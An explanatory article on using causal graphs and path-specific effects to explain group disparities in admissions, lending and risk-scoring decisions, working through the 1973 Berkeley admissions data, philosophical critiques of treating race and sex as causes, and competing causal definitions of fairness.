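# Explaining discrimination in algorithmic decisions with causal graphs: path-specific effects and what non-experts can learn from them

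## Why a gap between groups needs a causal explanation

Causal analysis of discrimination, a field of statistics and computer science, studies how a characteristic such as sex, race or age affects decisions about people. Its main tool is the causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which and never form a loop. When two groups fare differently under a lending, hiring or risk-scoring system, analysts use the graph to work out how much of the difference arises through each path from the characteristic to the decision. The field's standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, where committees of professors made the decisions without software.

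### The Berkeley figures

For the fall of 1973, Berkeley decided on 12,763 graduate applications, 8,442 from men and 4,321 from women. It admitted about 44 percent of the men and 35 percent of the women. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell calculated that Berkeley would have admitted 277 more women if it had admitted both sexes at the same rate, a difference far larger than chance could explain.

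Departments make the admissions decisions, so the next step was to find the ones responsible for the gap. Of the 101 departments, 85 had women among their applicants and rejected at least one person. Four of these admitted significantly fewer women than expected, a total shortfall of 26, and six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, a total shortfall of 64. The paper noted that so large a campus-wide deficit of women "ought not simply to disappear" when admissions are examined by department.

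The gap disappeared because men and women had applied to different departments. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English but 2 percent of the applicants to mechanical engineering, and the departments that drew many women tended to be harder to get into. When Bickel and colleagues calculated how many women each department would be expected to admit and added up the results, the total was 60 fewer than the number of women actually admitted.

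The six largest departments make the pattern easy to see. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, a textbook treatment of the case, give these figures:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
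| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| Total | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Four of the six departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. But half of the men, and only 7 percent of the women, applied to departments A or B, where most applicants got in. Freedman and colleagues recalculated the overall rates as if men and women had applied to the departments in the same proportions. The rates become 39 percent for men and 43 percent for women, which reverses the gap. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

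Berkeley as a whole admitted women less often than men, although most of its departments did not. These facts don't explain how the gap arose. Bickel and colleagues attributed it to earlier schooling, which had steered women towards crowded fields. They may well be right, but admissions counts cannot establish a causal claim like this.

### Arrows, paths and what lies on them

Sex is the *sensitive attribute* here, the characteristic on which society restricts discrimination. Statutes on employment, credit and housing list such characteristics. In other areas, the choice depends on the history and setting of the decision, as *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) points out. The *target* is the variable at the end of the graph, here the decision to admit. In other cases it is a prediction, such as a credit score, or the real-world outcome that the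 score predicts, such as repayment. The choice of target matters because a gap in scores is different from a gap in repayment. The *disparity* is the observed difference in the target between the groups, before any explanation. At Berkeley it was about nine percentage points.

The usual graph of the case has three arrows:

- sex → department
- department → admission
- sex → admission

An *arrow* from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second even if everything else in the graph stays the same. A *path* is a chain of one or more arrows. Two paths lead from sex to admission. One is a single arrow, and the influence along it is the *direct effect*. The other runs through the choice of department, which is a *mediator*, meaning a variable that the sensitive attribute influences and that in turn influences the target. Influence through mediators is the *indirect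 effect*. Whether the choice of department excuses the gap is a separate, moral question.

Some disparities between groups are not caused by the sensitive attribute. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a hiring program suspected of political bias. Richer candidates are more often conservative, and they are also selected more often because they could afford better universities and expensive training. Conservatives would then do better than liberals even if politics had no effect on the program's decisions. Wealth is a *confounder* here, a variable associated with both the sensitive attribute and the target that does not lie on a causal path from one to the other. The share of a disparity that confounders produce is its *spurious part*.

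The same imaginary program uses home addresses. If political belief affects where people live, the address is both a mediator and a *proxy*, meaning a feature that carries information about the sensitive attribute into the decision. An employer would struggle to justify selecting staff by neighbourhood.

### Observing a value and setting it

The hiring example depends on the difference between observing a variable and setting it, which ordinary statistics has no symbol for. An analyst can observe what share of conservative candidates the program selects, written P(selected | conservative). The analyst can also ask what share it would select if someone could make candidates conservative without changing their wealth, written P(selected | do(conservative)). The *do-operator* represents setting a variable. On the graph, this means erasing every arrow that points into the variable, fixing its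 value, and following the effects along the remaining arrows. Erasing the arrow from wealth to belief removes the spurious part of the gap.

Nobody can assign sex or race to applicants in an experiment, so analysts calculate the effect of setting a value from observed data and an assumed graph. In the usual graph for Berkeley, no arrow points into sex, so observing an applicant's sex and setting it give the same answer. For department, the answers may differ. If only women with outstanding records dared to apply to engineering in 1973, we would learn something about a woman's record by observing that she applied there, but not by setting her department to engineering. If the department then admitted men and women at equal rates, it would have held the women to a higher standard.

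Bickel and colleagues had ruled this out by assuming that men and women applying to the same discipline were equally qualified, though they conceded in the same article that the assumption was "clearly false in its most extensive sense." The statistician William Kruskal raised a version of the objection at the time. Comparing men and women within departments can mislead if something unrecorded, such as the applicant's state of residence, affects both the choice of department and the decision.

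In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) took up Kruskal's point half a century later. They allowed for an unmeasured common cause of department and admission and found, in every one of a million simulated draws, that a graph with no arrow from sex to admission could still have produced the figures for the six departments. Graphs with the arrow fit too, so they concluded that the fairness of the decisions is "undecidable" from these data.

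This verdict is a weaker defence of Berkeley than it sounds. The data can fail the test only if some department's share of all male applicants and its share of all female applicants add up to more than 100 percent. The largest sum in the table is 44 percent, for department C, so the data would have passed even if C had admitted every man and rejected every woman.

A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened in a particular case if some variable had taken another value, given what did happen. For example, suppose the English department rejected a woman, and an analyst wants to know whether it would have admitted her had she been a man. The analyst uses everything on record about her to infer the background factors in her case, changes her sex in the model, and recomputes the decision.

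The question is still ambiguous, because she might have applied to engineering if she were a man. Bhadane and colleagues quote the version that Judea Pearl, a founder of the field, prefers for Berkeley, in which the women keep their choice of department and change only the sex on the form. This isolates the direct path. More generally, analysts can change the sensitive attribute along chosen paths only and hold it fixed along the others. The resulting change in the target is a *path-specific effect*.

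### Why deleting the sensitive attribute fails

A common proposal for making software fair is to leave the sensitive attribute out of its inputs. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MSE 125, calls this the "folk theory" of fairness and uses ZIP codes as a counterexample. If ZIP code is correlated with both race and the outcome, a model without race as an input can still produce different predictions for different racial groups.

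A model can learn to use proxies for race without being programmed to. Training adjusts the model to make its predictions more accurate, and if race would have improved them, so will proxies for race. Each proxy can be weak. Women may be only slightly more likely than men to visit a given website, but a browsing history includes many websites, which together can predict a person's sex with high accuracy. Removing the obvious proxies one at a time therefore offers little protection.

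Even without proxies of this sort, deletion removes only the direct arrow. Suppose each of the six Berkeley departments had judged applicants without knowing their sex, and had admitted men and women alike at its actual overall admission rate. Together they would have admitted about 45 percent of the men and just under 30 percent of the women. That gap would have come entirely through the choice of department, and it is almost exactly the gap that the real committees produced.

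Checking the groups' overall rates does not help either. Bickel and colleagues described two versions of an invented university with two departments, machismatics and social warfare. In both versions, 400 men and 200 women apply to machismatics, and 150 men and 450 women apply to social warfare.

| Admitted | Even-handed version | Biased version |
|---|---|---|
| Machismatics | 200 men, 100 women | 250 men, 50 women |
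| Social warfare | 50 men, 150 women | 0 men, 200 women |
| Whole university | 250 men (45%), 250 women (38%) | 250 men (45%), 250 women (38%) |

In the even-handed version, each department admits the same fraction of each sex. In the biased version, machismatics heavily favours men, and social warfare rejects every man. The university-wide admission rates are the same in both versions, so any metric computed from those rates alone gives both universities the same score.

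A breakdown by department would tell them apart. But choosing to break the figures down by department, rather than by age or home state, already depends on a view of what influences what. A causal graph makes that view explicit so that others can dispute it.

### Treatment and impact in law

The law makes a related distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in the US, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination, called disparate impact in the US, means applying an apparently neutral rule that burdens one group more than others and lacks an adequate justification. In the classic US case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the Supreme Court struck down a company's high-school diploma requirement because it disproportionately excluded Black workers and the company could not show that the jobs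 required a diploma. The legal terms do not correspond exactly to direct and indirect effects. For example, an employer who screens by neighbourhood in order to keep out a racial group commits disparate treatment, although the influence runs through a mediator. US federal agencies have recently been abandoning disparate impact. The Education Department now counts only intentional discrimination, as ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission followed in August 2026. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the commission argued that claims without discriminatory intent exceed its authority and in effect make companies take race into account. In October, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old disparate impact guidelines,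 as reported in Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

### Who needs the explanation

Regulators need a causal explanation of a gap before they punish anyone. Bickel and colleagues warned in a footnote that federal agencies relying on the university-wide totals would have felt justified in withholding large research funds from Berkeley, which would have hurt women students as well as men. A university or an employer that wants to close a gap also needs to know where to act, since, as Bickel and colleagues wrote, "if prejudicial treatment is to be minimized, it must first be located accurately."

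Courts need causal explanations as evidence but have often had to decide cases without them. Binkyte and colleagues describe two US cases, *Loomis*, about a program that predicts reoffending, and *Pickett*, about a program that matches DNA samples. The defendants wanted the software examined to find out what determined its results. In *Pickett*, experts estimated that this could take eight and a half years. Both courts relied instead on general expert opinion that the programs worked well. That is a poor substitute for a causal explanation, since a program can work well overall even if a person's sex or race affects a particular result.

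Judges and loan officers also use these systems. Mitchell and colleagues describe how a judge receives a prediction about an arrested person, or a loan officer receives one about repayment, and then has to make the actual decision. These users want to know whether the prediction already reflects something they should discount. A rejected applicant has a narrower, counterfactual question, which is whether the decision would have been different if they had belonged to another group. Few of these people have any training in causal inference, so an explanation has to make sense to non-experts.

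## Drawing the graph

Someone has to draw a causal graph before anyone can tell a rejected applicant how much her group counted against her, and much of the disagreement about the answer starts with how to draw it. Suppose a lender's program receives each applicant's group, home district and income, and approves one group less often than another. An analyst who wants to explain the gap has to decide which variable goes at the end of the graph, which features to include, where to place each one and which arrows to leave out.

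### The program's decision or the real outcome

The graph could end in approval, which is the program's output, or in repayment, which happens in the world. These targets need different graphs even if the features are the same. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, show why with an example about basketball. Suppose that a player's sex influences height, height determines position on the court, and position determines how many points the player scores in a season. The graph for real points is a single chain:

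- sex → height → position → points

Suppose someone trains a model to predict the points from sex, height and position. An ordinary training procedure uses all three as inputs, so the graph for the *predicted* points needs an arrow from each of them to the prediction. The graph for real points has no arrow from sex or height to the points. An analyst who reused that graph would conclude that sex has no direct effect on the prediction, and could miss a model that predicts fewer points for women because of their sex.

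The analyst can use a program's list of inputs to draw the arrows into its output. If the lender's program receives only group, district and income, anything else about an applicant can affect the decision only through those three. The lender's code doesn't show the arrows among these features. Whether and how group influences district, for example, is a question about society, and the evidence has to come from research on housing.

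If the target is repayment, nobody can list all the inputs, because people miss payments for reasons no lender records, such as illness and divorce. The same is true when a loan officer makes the decision after seeing the program's score, because the officer may also respond to an accent or a handshake. Nobody could list all the inputs to the Berkeley admissions committees' decisions either, which is one reason statisticians still argue about them.

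### Which features to include

A graph of a program's decision should contain every input the program uses. Suppose the lender also used credit history but the graph omitted it. Any effect of group through credit history would then be counted as part of the direct effect, the arrow from group to approval, because a direct effect is the part that passes through no mediator *in the graph*. An analyst can therefore shrink a direct effect by adding mediators.

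The lawsuit over Harvard's undergraduate admissions was partly a dispute about which applicant characteristics a statistical model should include. The plaintiffs' expert, the economist Peter Arcidiacono, fitted a model to Harvard's past decisions and found that Asian-American applicants fared worse than white applicants with the same recorded characteristics. Harvard's expert, David Card, used a different set of characteristics, which included interview performance, and the gap disappeared. Statistics alone can't settle which of them was right, because the answer depends partly on whether race influenced the interviewers' ratings. If it did, comparing applicants with equal ratings would remove some of the effect the plaintiffs were looking for.

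These graphs can't include some causes of discrimination, because their nodes describe individual applicants. Suppose a university cut the budgets of whichever departments attracted the most women. Women would find it harder to get in, but the policy is not a characteristic of any applicant, so the graph would have no node for it, and the harm would look like an effect of the women's own choice of department.

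### Mediator or confounder

To tell a mediator from a confounder, the analyst has to ask whether the sensitive attribute influences the feature. Timing sometimes settles this, since nothing about a person can influence their year of birth. District is harder to classify. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) gives zip code as an example of a confounder, which makes sense if it means the place where the applicant's parents already lived. But if landlords and estate agents treat members of one group worse, then group influences where an adult applicant lives now. For the imaginary lender, district means current address, so it is a mediator.

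Misclassifying a variable can hide discrimination. If a lender refuses everyone from Black neighbourhoods (redlining), an analyst who classes district as a confounder will report that much of the resulting racial gap is spurious.

Two variables may influence each other. For example, a religious upbringing can steer people away from university, and university can lead people to give up their religion. Since a causal graph can't contain loops, the analyst has to pick a direction or split religion into two nodes, one for childhood and one for later life.

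Published analyses disagree about how to classify even common features. Plečko and Bareinboim list education among the typical mediators. In *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) classify education as a confounder of sex and income in US census data. This implies that sex doesn't affect how much schooling a person gets, which is hard to believe of any generation in the data. When they chose other confounders and mediators, the estimated effect of sex fell almost to zero.

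### What a missing arrow claims

An arrow only allows for an influence, which may turn out to be zero. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with a simplified Berkeley. Half the applicants are men. Women choose a science department with probability 0.5, and men with probability 0.5 + λ. An applicant's chance of admission is

0.1 + αX + βD,

where X is 1 for men and 0 for women, and D is 1 for science and 0 for other departments. Men's admission rate then exceeds women's by α + λβ. If α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7, the gap is 14 percentage points, about the same as in Berkeley's six largest departments, and the committees ignore sex completely. If α = 0.14 and λ = 0, the gap is again 14 points, and all of it comes from committees favouring men. Both versions fit the usual graph with its three arrows. An analyst who draws sex → admission is therefore not accusing anyone of anything.

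The commitments lie in the arrows that the analyst leaves out. A missing arrow means that one variable certainly does not influence another directly. The graph for the imaginary lender has three paths:

- group → district → approval
- group → income → approval
- group → approval

The graph has no arrow between district and income, which means that neither influences the other. In any real city, where people live and what they earn do influence each other, but this simplification keeps the two routes separate. An arrow from income to district would create a fourth path, group → income → district → approval, and someone would have to decide whether it belonged with income or with district.

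The graph also leaves out hidden common causes, which analysts usually draw as a dashed line with an arrowhead at each end. William Kruskal objected that the Berkeley study had missed a common cause of this kind, linking department and admission. If the graph includes every input to the lender's program, no hidden cause can link district and approval, because the program responds only to its inputs. But a hidden cause could still link district with income, or group with either of them.

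Tang and colleagues warn that people also draw graphs of the world as it ought to be. Someone who thinks height should not decide a basketball player's position might leave out the arrow from height to position. This is reasonable in a picture of an ideal league, but a mistake in a graph meant to explain this season's scores. Similarly, an analyst who believes race should not influence where people live still has to draw group → district.

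### The standard fairness model

Drawing every arrow takes a lot of knowledge. Among seven variables there are 21 pairs, and the analyst needs a view on each. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore proposed a template, the *standard fairness model*, which sorts all the variables into four groups. They apply it to COMPAS, a program that courts in Broward County, Florida, have used to predict reoffending. Here is their sorting next to the one for the imaginary lender:

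| Part of the model | COMPAS | Imaginary lender |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive attribute | race | group |
| Confounders | sex, age | none |
| Mediators | juvenile offences, prior offences, degree of the charge | district, income |
| Target | classification as high-risk | approval |

The arrows between the groups are always the same. The attribute and the confounders may each influence the mediators and the target, and the mediators may influence the target. A dashed line joins the attribute to the confounders because they are associated, although neither causes the other. The template has no other dashed lines, so an analyst who uses it assumes that no hidden cause links any other pair of groups.

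With COMPAS, the analyst only has to sort five features into two groups and judge whether that grouping is believable. A theorem in lecture slides from Columbia University shows that the directions of the arrows within a group do not affect the direct, indirect and spurious parts of the disparity, so the analyst does not need to know whether juvenile offences influence the degree of a later charge.

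The drawback is that the template doesn't separate the variables within a group. For the lender, it gives a single indirect effect that combines district with income. Many people would accept a lender's use of income but object to its use of district, and the combined effect doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each. In the lecture slides *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Bareinboim and Plecko acknowledge that under the template, a company can plead business necessity only for all of the mediators or none of them, and likewise for the confounders. To excuse only some, the analyst has to return to the full graph and specify the arrows that the template left out.

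The template also doesn't prevent users from assigning a feature to the wrong category. It may even make this mistake easier, because putting zip code in a box marked "confounders" feels like a much smaller claim than stating that race has no influence on where people live.

### What the node for race or sex stands for

In the Berkeley graph, the node for sex can stand for the box an applicant ticked on the form when the arrow leads to admission, because a committee could read it. Ticking that box didn't make anyone interested in engineering, however, and Bickel and colleagues traced the choice of department to earlier schooling. For the arrow to department, the node therefore has to stand for years of being treated as a girl or a boy.

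The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann thinks the problem goes beyond an ambiguous label. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) sets out her argument, which starts from the view that race is a social category made up of practices, institutions and expectations as well as looks or ancestry. If part of being Black in the United States is facing worse schools and a worse job market, then worse schooling is part of race, rather than a later effect that an analyst could hold fixed while changing race. An analyst who compares a Black and a white applicant with identical schooling, income and address has then set aside much of what made one Black and the other white.

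Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply this argument to causal graphs. Separating direct from indirect effects requires *modularity*, the assumption that an analyst can change one causal link without changing the others. They argue that this assumption fails for social categories. In their example, a "Catholic" node has arrows to attending Sunday Mass and believing that the Pope is infallible. Modularity would let the analyst send every Catholic to synagogue on Saturdays instead, without changing what "Catholic" means or any of its other effects. But Mass and the Pope are part of what makes the religion Catholicism, roughly as hydrogen atoms are part of what makes a molecule water.

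They argue that the same is true of sex. Part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society is that more men apply to mathematics departments and that people think of mathematics as male. A graph that shows choice of department as a separate effect of sex represents sex as a bodily trait with the same meaning in any society.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's best example is an admissions officer who turns down people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is unfair, but it isn't the kind of wrong that discrimination law exists to prevent, because nothing else in life depends on earlobes. If schools and employers also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, the officer's habit would be a different and more serious wrong. So the influence that runs through the mediators helps make the direct effect a matter of discrimination. An analyst who excludes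 that influence to calculate the direct effect may have lost the reason for caring about it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that separating direct from mediated effects has "few normative or metaphysical justifications." They would prefer diagrams of what makes up a category, though they only sketch the idea and don't offer a way to calculate with it.

The earlobe example shows that even a large direct effect can't establish wrongful discrimination without an account of why the category matters, but it doesn't show that the effect is meaningless. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann grant that one could tell a decision-maker that a candidate is a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility, and observe the decision. This kind of test is easier with software. An analyst can change the group field without changing the lender's code, so the arrows into approval really are modular. The objection is much stronger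 against group → district and group → income, because there is no code to rerun for these. A world in which group had no bearing on where people live would be a different society, in which the group might not mean the same thing.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what an analyst would have to change to evaluate the claim that a lender would have approved Nora's loan if she were not Latina. On one view, races do not exist, so there is nothing to change. On another, race is a social construction tied to a history of injustice, so it can't change while that history stays the same. Nora's race could change while she otherwise stayed the same only if race were a biological trait, a view Kasirzadeh and Smart reject as scientifically outdated.

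Kasirzadeh and Smart's main target is *counterfactual fairness*, a criterion under which a prediction is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Features that race influences in the model, such as income, change along with race, so they are wrong to describe the criterion as holding everything else about the person fixed. But the model then has to supply the income that a non-Latina Nora would have had, and it's fair to ask who that person is. Kasirzadeh and Smart accept that analysts can still use counterfactuals, but want them to state which view of race they have adopted, why, and what they assume stays the same.

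### Names, database fields and proxies

If the objection is right, it is a problem for the law as well as for the graphs. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2020 US Supreme Court decision in which the test for whether an employer acted because of sex is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." Defenders of causal analysis have therefore looked for something that an analyst can actually change.

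Experimenters change what the decision-maker sees. In a 2004 audit study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, and also benefited more from better qualifications. In a graph of this experiment, the race node stands for *perceived* race. Mitchell and colleagues describe the dispute behind this choice. Judea Pearl accepts the counterfactual "if they had been white" without asking how it would come about, while other statisticians accept only counterfactuals that specify an intervention, such as putting a different name on the résumé.

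Kasirzadeh and Smart reject perceived race too, arguing that people have no agreed perception of race. This argument proves less than they suggest, because an experimenter can find that employers prefer Greg to Jamal without any theory of race. She does need one to explain why she chose those names. As the Phenomenal World essay points out, nobody runs audit studies on Katie and Claire, although employers might well prefer one of them. Greg and Jamal are worth comparing because of what the names mean in a society with a particular history.

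For software, the recorded group is the equivalent of the name. An auditor changes that field, leaves the others alone and runs the program again. This is easy and exact, and it doesn't require imagining a different person. But if the program has no such field, the auditor has nothing to change, even if the program has learned to infer the group from other inputs.

Both versions also remove the indirect paths. The name on a résumé or the entry in a database did not determine where the applicant lives or what she earns, so if the node stands for the entry, the graph cannot have arrows from group to district and income. District and income are still associated with the entry because the applicant's history shaped all three, so they become confounders instead of mediators. Mitchell and colleagues draw a graph with a similar structure, in which a historical process produces both a person's race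 and their social and economic position at birth. When the node stands for the entry, the part of the lender's gap that runs through district counts as spurious, and a lender that refused whole neighbourhoods could pass a test for effects of the entry.

Another option is to leave race alone and change the proxy, as the computer scientist Niki Kilbertus and colleagues proposed in 2017. If district is the proxy, they would require that

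P(approval | do(district = a)) = P(approval | do(district = b))

for any two districts a and b. The lender can check this by changing the district on each application and seeing whether the approval rate changes. Kasirzadeh and Smart say in a footnote that their criticism covers this work too, but changing an address doesn't require anyone to say what race is. Choosing the proxies does, since someone has to explain why district stands in for race and income does not. Nor does the test measure how much of the gap comes from district. A program could respond strongly to district and produce no gap at all if both groups lived in the same places.

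Mossé and colleagues keep race itself as the cause and reject the idea that everything belongs in a single graph. A bird that has learned to peck at red things will peck at a crimson one both because it is crimson and because it is red. These explanations don't compete, and it makes no sense to ask for the effect of red with crimson held fixed. Similarly, they treat race as a coarse description of many finer facts about a person, so changing someone's race means changing some of those facts. The analyst has to list the facts that make up race, and anyone who disagrees can dispute the list.

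This answers the objection that race can't be a cause, but it doesn't settle what belongs on the list. If district is on the list, a lender that uses district is using race, and group → district is no longer a causal arrow. Otherwise, district can be a mediator, which is how the graph for the imaginary lender treats it. In that graph, "group" means membership of a social group from birth, and district and income are consequences of how society treats its members. Changing the group along group → approval means changing the field that the program reads. Changing it along the other paths means giving the applicant the district or income she would have had as a member of the other group. Anyone who thinks that living in certain districts is part of belonging to the group should reject this graph, along with any calculation of how much of the gap runs through district.

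## Deciding which paths count as discrimination

The graph for the imaginary lender shows three paths from group to approval, but it doesn't show whether any of them is wrong. People have to decide that, and they may accept the path through income while objecting to the other two.

Researchers have tried to turn judgments like these into definitions that work for any graph. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) compares nineteen such definitions. Much of the disagreement is about paths that nobody has judged yet.

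### Resolving variables and proxies

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) proposed two definitions of discrimination that start from opposite presumptions. One relies on *resolving variables*, which are mediators that the sensitive attribute affects but whose influence on the decision people accept as legitimate. A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if some path of arrows runs from the sensitive attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptic's viewpoint, because every path is suspect until someone justifies it. If a regulator accepts income as resolving, the lender's other two paths still count as unresolved discrimination.

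From what they call the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it runs through a *proxy*. In their definition, a proxy is any feature downstream of the sensitive attribute that people choose to label as one because they think it should not affect the prediction. The test of changing the district on every application is a special case of their general condition. A predictor R shows no *proxy discrimination* based on a proxy P if

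P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

for any two values p and p′.

In the lender's graph, district influences nothing except approval, so the lender can meet this condition by ignoring district. But the condition still allows the path group → approval, because that path contains no proxy. An analyst can rule it out by labelling the recorded group as a proxy too. That would fit the paper, which separates race as a concept from the signs of it that a program can read, such as a name.

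A model can fail the condition even if it ignores a proxy, because the proxy may influence other features that the model uses. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that selects programmers by years of experience and gives almost no weight to their degree subject. Computer science students program during their degrees, so setting everyone's subject to computer science would raise their experience and therefore their scores. If degree subject is a proxy for sex, the model fails the condition.

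Kilbertus and colleagues would have the model use the proxy to cancel the proxy's own influence. If a computer science degree adds β years of experience, the model should score applicants on

experience − β × degree,

where degree is 1 for computer science graduates and 0 for everyone else. With β = 2, a computer science graduate with five years of experience gets the same score as a history graduate with three.

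Removing unresolved discrimination can be harder. Suppose the lender also looks at savings, which depend on income and on inheritance, which differs between the groups. The regulator accepts the influence of income but objects to the influence of inheritance. To remove only the influence of inheritance, the lender would have to adjust savings according to each applicant's group. A lender that isn't allowed to know the group generally has to stop using savings altogether, and loses the legitimate information too.

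### Redlining attributes and counterfactual fairness

*A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2017) uses a loan graph with the same three paths as the imaginary lender's. It defines a *redlining attribute* as a feature whose use in the decision nobody can objectively justify. Direct discrimination is the effect along group → approval, and indirect discrimination is the effect along all paths that contain at least one redlining attribute. In the paper's example, zip code is a redlining attribute and income is not. As from the benevolent viewpoint, an indirect path is acceptable if nobody has labelled any feature on it, but the direct path always counts as discrimination.

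*Counterfactual fairness*, the criterion that Kasirzadeh and Smart criticised, needs no labels. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction Ŷ fair to an applicant with features x and group a if

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other group a′. Ŷ(a′) is the prediction she would have received as a member of group a′. Because her district and income change with her group, the definition excuses none of the paths. Influence along one path can remain only if influence along another cancels it.

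The simplest way to comply is to use only features that the sensitive attribute doesn't affect. The lender has none, so it would have to estimate the background factors behind income and district. A crude way to do this for income is to compare each applicant's income with the average for her group. If the groups earn $60,000 and $45,000 on average, an applicant from the poorer group who earns $50,000 ranks the same as one from the richer group who earns $65,000.

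Kusner and colleagues tried this kind of adjustment on records of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from college grades and entrance exam scores. The typical prediction error rose from 0.873 for a model that used all the variables, including race and sex, to 0.918 for the adjusted model. The increase is modest, and part of it may not be a real loss of accuracy, because they believe the first-year grades are themselves biased.

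A lender that adopted this definition would also have to approve both groups at the same rate if nothing in the graph influences group. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the definition is basically equivalent to equal rates. Silva (2024), who helped write the original definition, disagreed in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He pointed out that a predictor with equal rates can still be counterfactually unfair in some causal model that fits the data. For example, a lender could approve the richest half of one group and the poorest half of the other. The rates would match, but many applicants would have received a different answer as members of the other group.

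One compromise is to change the sensitive attribute only along the paths that people consider unfair, and to require that the decision stay the same. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) defines fairness this way. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) treats ordinary counterfactual fairness as the special case in which every path is considered unfair. With this compromise, someone must again decide which paths are unfair.

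### Where the definitions disagree about the lender

Suppose the regulator labels income as resolving and district as both a proxy and a redlining attribute. The definitions then give these verdicts:

| Definition | Group → approval | Path through district | Path through income | Path through an unlabelled feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unresolved discrimination | Objectionable | Objectionable | Acceptable | Objectionable |
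| Proxy discrimination | Acceptable, unless the recorded group is a proxy | Objectionable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Redlining attributes | Objectionable | Objectionable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Counterfactual fairness | Objectionable | Objectionable | Objectionable | Objectionable |

Only counterfactual fairness rejects the path through income. The definitions agree about the path through district, but this depends on how district is labelled. If the lender persuaded the regulator that district was a legitimate consideration, the path through district would become acceptable under every definition except counterfactual fairness. The last column matters most in practice, because real programs have many features and some may never be judged.

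The definitions also disagree about paths that contain both kinds of feature. Adding an arrow from income to district would create one such path, group → income → district → approval. It isn't unresolved discrimination, because income is a resolving variable, but Zhang and colleagues would count it as indirect discrimination because district is a redlining attribute. Binkyte and colleagues hold that one legitimate mediator is enough to justify a whole path. That seems too generous here, because the lender already knows the applicant's income and this rule would let it penalise her again for living where that income allowed.

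### Contested mediators

Department choice at Berkeley is the usual example of a resolving variable. Kilbertus and colleagues treat it as one, and *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* also treats the influence of sex through department choice as not unfair. Theories of justice explain both the appeal of this view and the objection to it. Tang and colleagues describe a family of theories that accept unequal outcomes if they result from people's responsible choices, and a stricter version, luck egalitarianism, that also limits inequalities due to brute luck. A woman who applied to English made a choice, but if her earlier schooling had steered her away from mathematics, as Bickel and colleagues believed happened to women, that choice was partly a result of bad luck.

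Whether a path counts as discrimination should also depend on who is accused. The English department can only admit people who apply to it, so applicants' choice of department is a good excuse for the department. It is a weaker excuse for the university, which can influence how many places each department offers, and no excuse for the schools. A label such as "resolving" is therefore incomplete without the decision-maker it applies to.

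The purpose of the decision matters more for home address. In their hiring example, Binkyte and colleagues regard community service as a good sign of suitability for the job, so an employer may justify a gap by candidates' records of service, but not by their addresses. A company that insures houses against floods, however, can hardly do without the address. A mortgage lender has some reason to consider the district because the house secures the loan, but that reason doesn't apply to an unsecured loan.

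A person's prior arrests depend partly on the police, although they look legitimate because they are part of the person's own record. Kusner and colleagues describe a city where housing is segregated by race and police make more arrests in the neighbourhoods they patrol more. Suppose two residents of different neighbourhoods each commit ten offences. If the police catch one offence in ten in the first neighbourhood and one in five in the second, the first resident will have about one arrest and the second about two. A program that counts arrests will rate the second resident as the greater risk.

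If the program's target is future arrests, its predictions may be accurate because the same patrols will go on making them. Accuracy therefore can't show that using arrests as a feature is fair. Labelling arrests as resolving would treat every path from race to the score that runs through them as non-discriminatory, including race → neighbourhood → policing → arrests → score. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller treatment would judge each path separately. They call this "tedious in practice," but it is worth doing for arrests.

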